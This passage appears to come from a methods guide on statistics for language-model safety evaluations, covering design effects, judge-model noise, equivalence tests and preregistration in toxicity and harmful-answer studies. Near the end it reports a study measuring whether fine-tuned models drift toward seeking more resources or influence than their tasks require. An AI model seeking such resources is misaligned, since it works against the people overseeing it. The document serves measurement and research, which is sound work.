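The study with 200 prompts and a drop of 0.010 shows what averaging could do for a toxicity score. The per-prompt differences had a variance of 0.0090. Suppose that a third of this is data noise and the rest is prediction noise. With K outputs per prompt in each condition, the standard error is

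SE = √((0.0030 + 0.0060 / K) / 200)

| Outputs per prompt | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0047 | 2.11 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.0040 | 2.48 | 0.01 |

Four outputs per prompt are enough to make the same drop significant. Increasing the number of outputs from 4 to 25 helps much less, and the standard error cannot fall below 0.0039 with any number of outputs, because the data noise remains.

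Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for averaging. On a test of code understanding, Wang found mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. Averaging can remove only the prediction noise, so the lower temperature left more noise that couldn't be removed. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, since it also changes the behaviour under study.

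### What a frozen model can't reveal

A null control on a fixed set of prompts measures only prediction noise. The frozen model's true change is zero on every prompt, so the choice of prompts doesn't matter. A real refinement method helps on some prompts more than on others, so its average effect also depends on which prompts are chosen, which is data noise. A drop that exceeds the null is therefore real for the prompts tested, but we need a paired test across prompts to tell whether it is likely to hold for others.

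Error bars based only on reruns have the same limitation. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks for agents, publishes such intervals. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared each of 17 models with the next one in the ranking. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. Requiring no overlap is a strict test for a difference, but the published intervals were clearly too narrow.

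The frozen model may also vary less than the changed one. Fraser and colleagues ran a test with 440 harmful requests five times on the same models at a temperature of 0.7. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones, enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation. For hate speech requests that the models fulfilled, they also measured toxicity with Perspective API. Fine-tuning made the scores of one model, Mistral-7B, both higher and more variable. A noise estimate based only on the original model could be too small, so researchers should also run the changed model several times.

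### Why 2,500 outputs are not 2,500 observations

Outputs for the same prompt resemble each other, so 25 outputs for each of 100 prompts carry less information than 2,500 independent ones. The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of the mean. If each prompt has k outputs, and the scores of two outputs for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

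For k = 25 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. The 2,500 outputs therefore give as much information as about 2,500 / 8.2 = 305 independent ones, and the correct standard error is √8.2, or about 2.9, times the naive one, which assumes the outputs are independent. If 10% of the outputs are toxic, the naive 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 11.2%, while the correct one runs from 6.6% to 13.4%.

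The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, which is Wang's data noise for a single model. This is why extra outputs soon stop helping:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 305 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
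| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1,136 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With 100 prompts, the equivalent number can never exceed 100 / 0.3 = 333. Generating 5 outputs for each of 500 prompts gives an equivalent number almost four times as large as generating 25 for each of 100, though both produce 2,500 outputs. This option isn't available for expected maximum toxicity, because its definition fixes the number of outputs per prompt.

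A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. One test that Miller examined contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.62 points and its naive one 0.86, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The refusal test in *Phantom Gains* had four answers per prompt and a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8, which implies a correlation of 0.27 to 0.6.

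The simple formula assumes the same number of outputs for every prompt. Miller's version doesn't, and it estimates the correlation directly from the data. For N outputs with scores s and mean s̄, it is

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different outputs for the same prompt. If these outputs tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

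An easier way to compare two methods is to average the outputs for each prompt and run the paired test on the 100 differences, which avoids having to estimate the correlation. Prompts can be related too. If several are paraphrases of one request, for example, the independent unit is the request. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and finds that those ignoring such grouping give biased estimates.

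### Noise from the choice of judge

When a language model scores the outputs, the result also depends on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Messing calculated standard errors that account for both. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Messing's result as 40% to 60%, but the higher range is from the November 2026 version of Messing's paper. With either range, correcting the standard error would reduce a t-statistic of 3.0 to 1.8 or less, below the usual threshold for significance.

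More data makes this problem worse. Messing used three judge models and five wordings of the instructions to score 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers, and treated the average of all 15 combinations as the true value. When a single combination scored 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 78% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval around that combination's result, which can differ from the true value. Averaging over several judges usually reduced the error more than any other single change.

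These figures don't apply directly to a drop in toxicity, because a judge's leniency cancels out if it is the same for the original and refined answers. Judges may also react differently to refined text, but Messing's method doesn't yet measure such interactions between the judge and the system under test. The correct adjustment for a refinement study could therefore be smaller or larger.

Kaplan attributes only 2% to 16% of the variability in a before-and-after comparison to the scoring model. This doesn't contradict Messing, because Kaplan had the same model score the same replies twice. The result shows that this model scored consistently, but a different model might still have scored the replies differently.

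### Testing for no meaningful change

Sometimes the aim is to show that a change did no harm, for example that a refinement loop using less compute leaves toxicity no higher than the original loop. A high p-value can't show this, but an equivalence test can. The test assumes that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data have to rule this out.

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the change is below the margin, and the other tests whether it is above minus the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between minus the margin and the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction, so it requires only the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise in toxicity to be below the margin.

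The table shows both kinds of test applied to four invented studies of the mean toxicity score. The margin is 0.010, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.095. A positive change means more toxicity.

| Prompts | Change | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Within ±0.010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.002 | −0.009 to 0.013 | p = 0.77 | Not shown |
| 800 | +0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | p = 0.55 | Yes |
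| 5,000 | +0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 | p = 0.003 | Yes |
| 200 | +0.025 | 0.014 to 0.036 | p < 0.001 | No |

The first study finds no significant difference but can't establish equivalence. The third finds a significant difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. If there is truly no difference, a study needs about 775 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within this margin.

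The non-inferiority margin has to suit the baseline rate. If 0.3% of outputs are toxic, a margin of three percentage points would allow the rate to rise elevenfold, to 3.3%.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested models on 2,400 prompts before and after training on ordinary instructions. The toxicity rate of Google's Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, while a Llama 2 chat model's rate went from 6.3% to 5.8%. For Llama 2, they conclude only that they found no credible difference. Their counts support the stronger claim that the rate did not rise by as much as one percentage point, because an unpaired 90% interval for the change runs from −1.6 to +0.6 points. However, this evidence is weaker than it would be if the one-point margin had been chosen before seeing the result.

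Kaplan tested for "drift", an unintended change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. One test had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Kaplan treated the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units. Kaplan reports the result as a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which lets readers apply their own margin.

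Each version of a model also answered every question twice, as a null control. On the questions about resources and influence, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the 5% expected by chance. But results for the unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers, so versions being compared should run on the same server.

In one experiment, three quarters of the training answers contained harmful medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model chose the acceptable answer 1.2 points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. The 95% interval ran from −3.2 to +1.4, so a drop of more than about three points is unlikely. But when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the gap grew to 30 points. A finding of no meaningful change therefore applies only to the settings tested.

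### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who chooses the margin, the measure or the test after seeing the data can often find a combination that gives the desired result. Writing down the analysis beforehand prevents this. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, did so when they tested whether a faster way of running language models led to more harmful answers. On 28 October 2026, before generating any answers to a new set of 889 requests, they fixed these rules:

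1. The method is non-inferior to the original model if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in harmful answers is below three percentage points.
2. The test applies separately to three models, with one named classifier and one type of prompt.
3. Other classifiers, prompt types and settings are secondary, and the paper reports all of them.

The share of harmful answers rose by 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points in the three models. The first two models passed. The third failed because its interval extended beyond the three-point margin, even though its estimate was below it. Without a rule fixed in advance, the researchers could have called 2.6 points "within the margin" or chosen a wider margin.

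The paper includes a digital fingerprint of the analysis script, and any edit to the script would change that fingerprint. Readers can use it to check that the published script is the one the plan refers to, but it proves when the script existed only if someone made the fingerprint public at the time.

The researchers also reran the original model with the requests in a different order, as a null control. Across 84 such comparisons in their main experiment, each with 472 requests, the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points. With this much noise, even an unchanged model would often have failed a much stricter margin. On the new requests, the average increase for the three models was only 0.3 points larger than that of a rerun (95% interval −0.7 to 1.3), though the researchers added this analysis afterwards.

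The main experiment was less strict, because the researchers chose its margin and primary tests only after the first two models had run. They disclose this and report which results remain significant when they count only the five models tested afterwards.

Kaplan dealt with a similar problem by collecting new data. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan studied two of them further because they had changed most. Results selected in this way tend to be exaggerated, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. The preliminary run had shown a fall of about 18 points on the questions about resources and influence, while the new questions on that topic showed a fall of 12.
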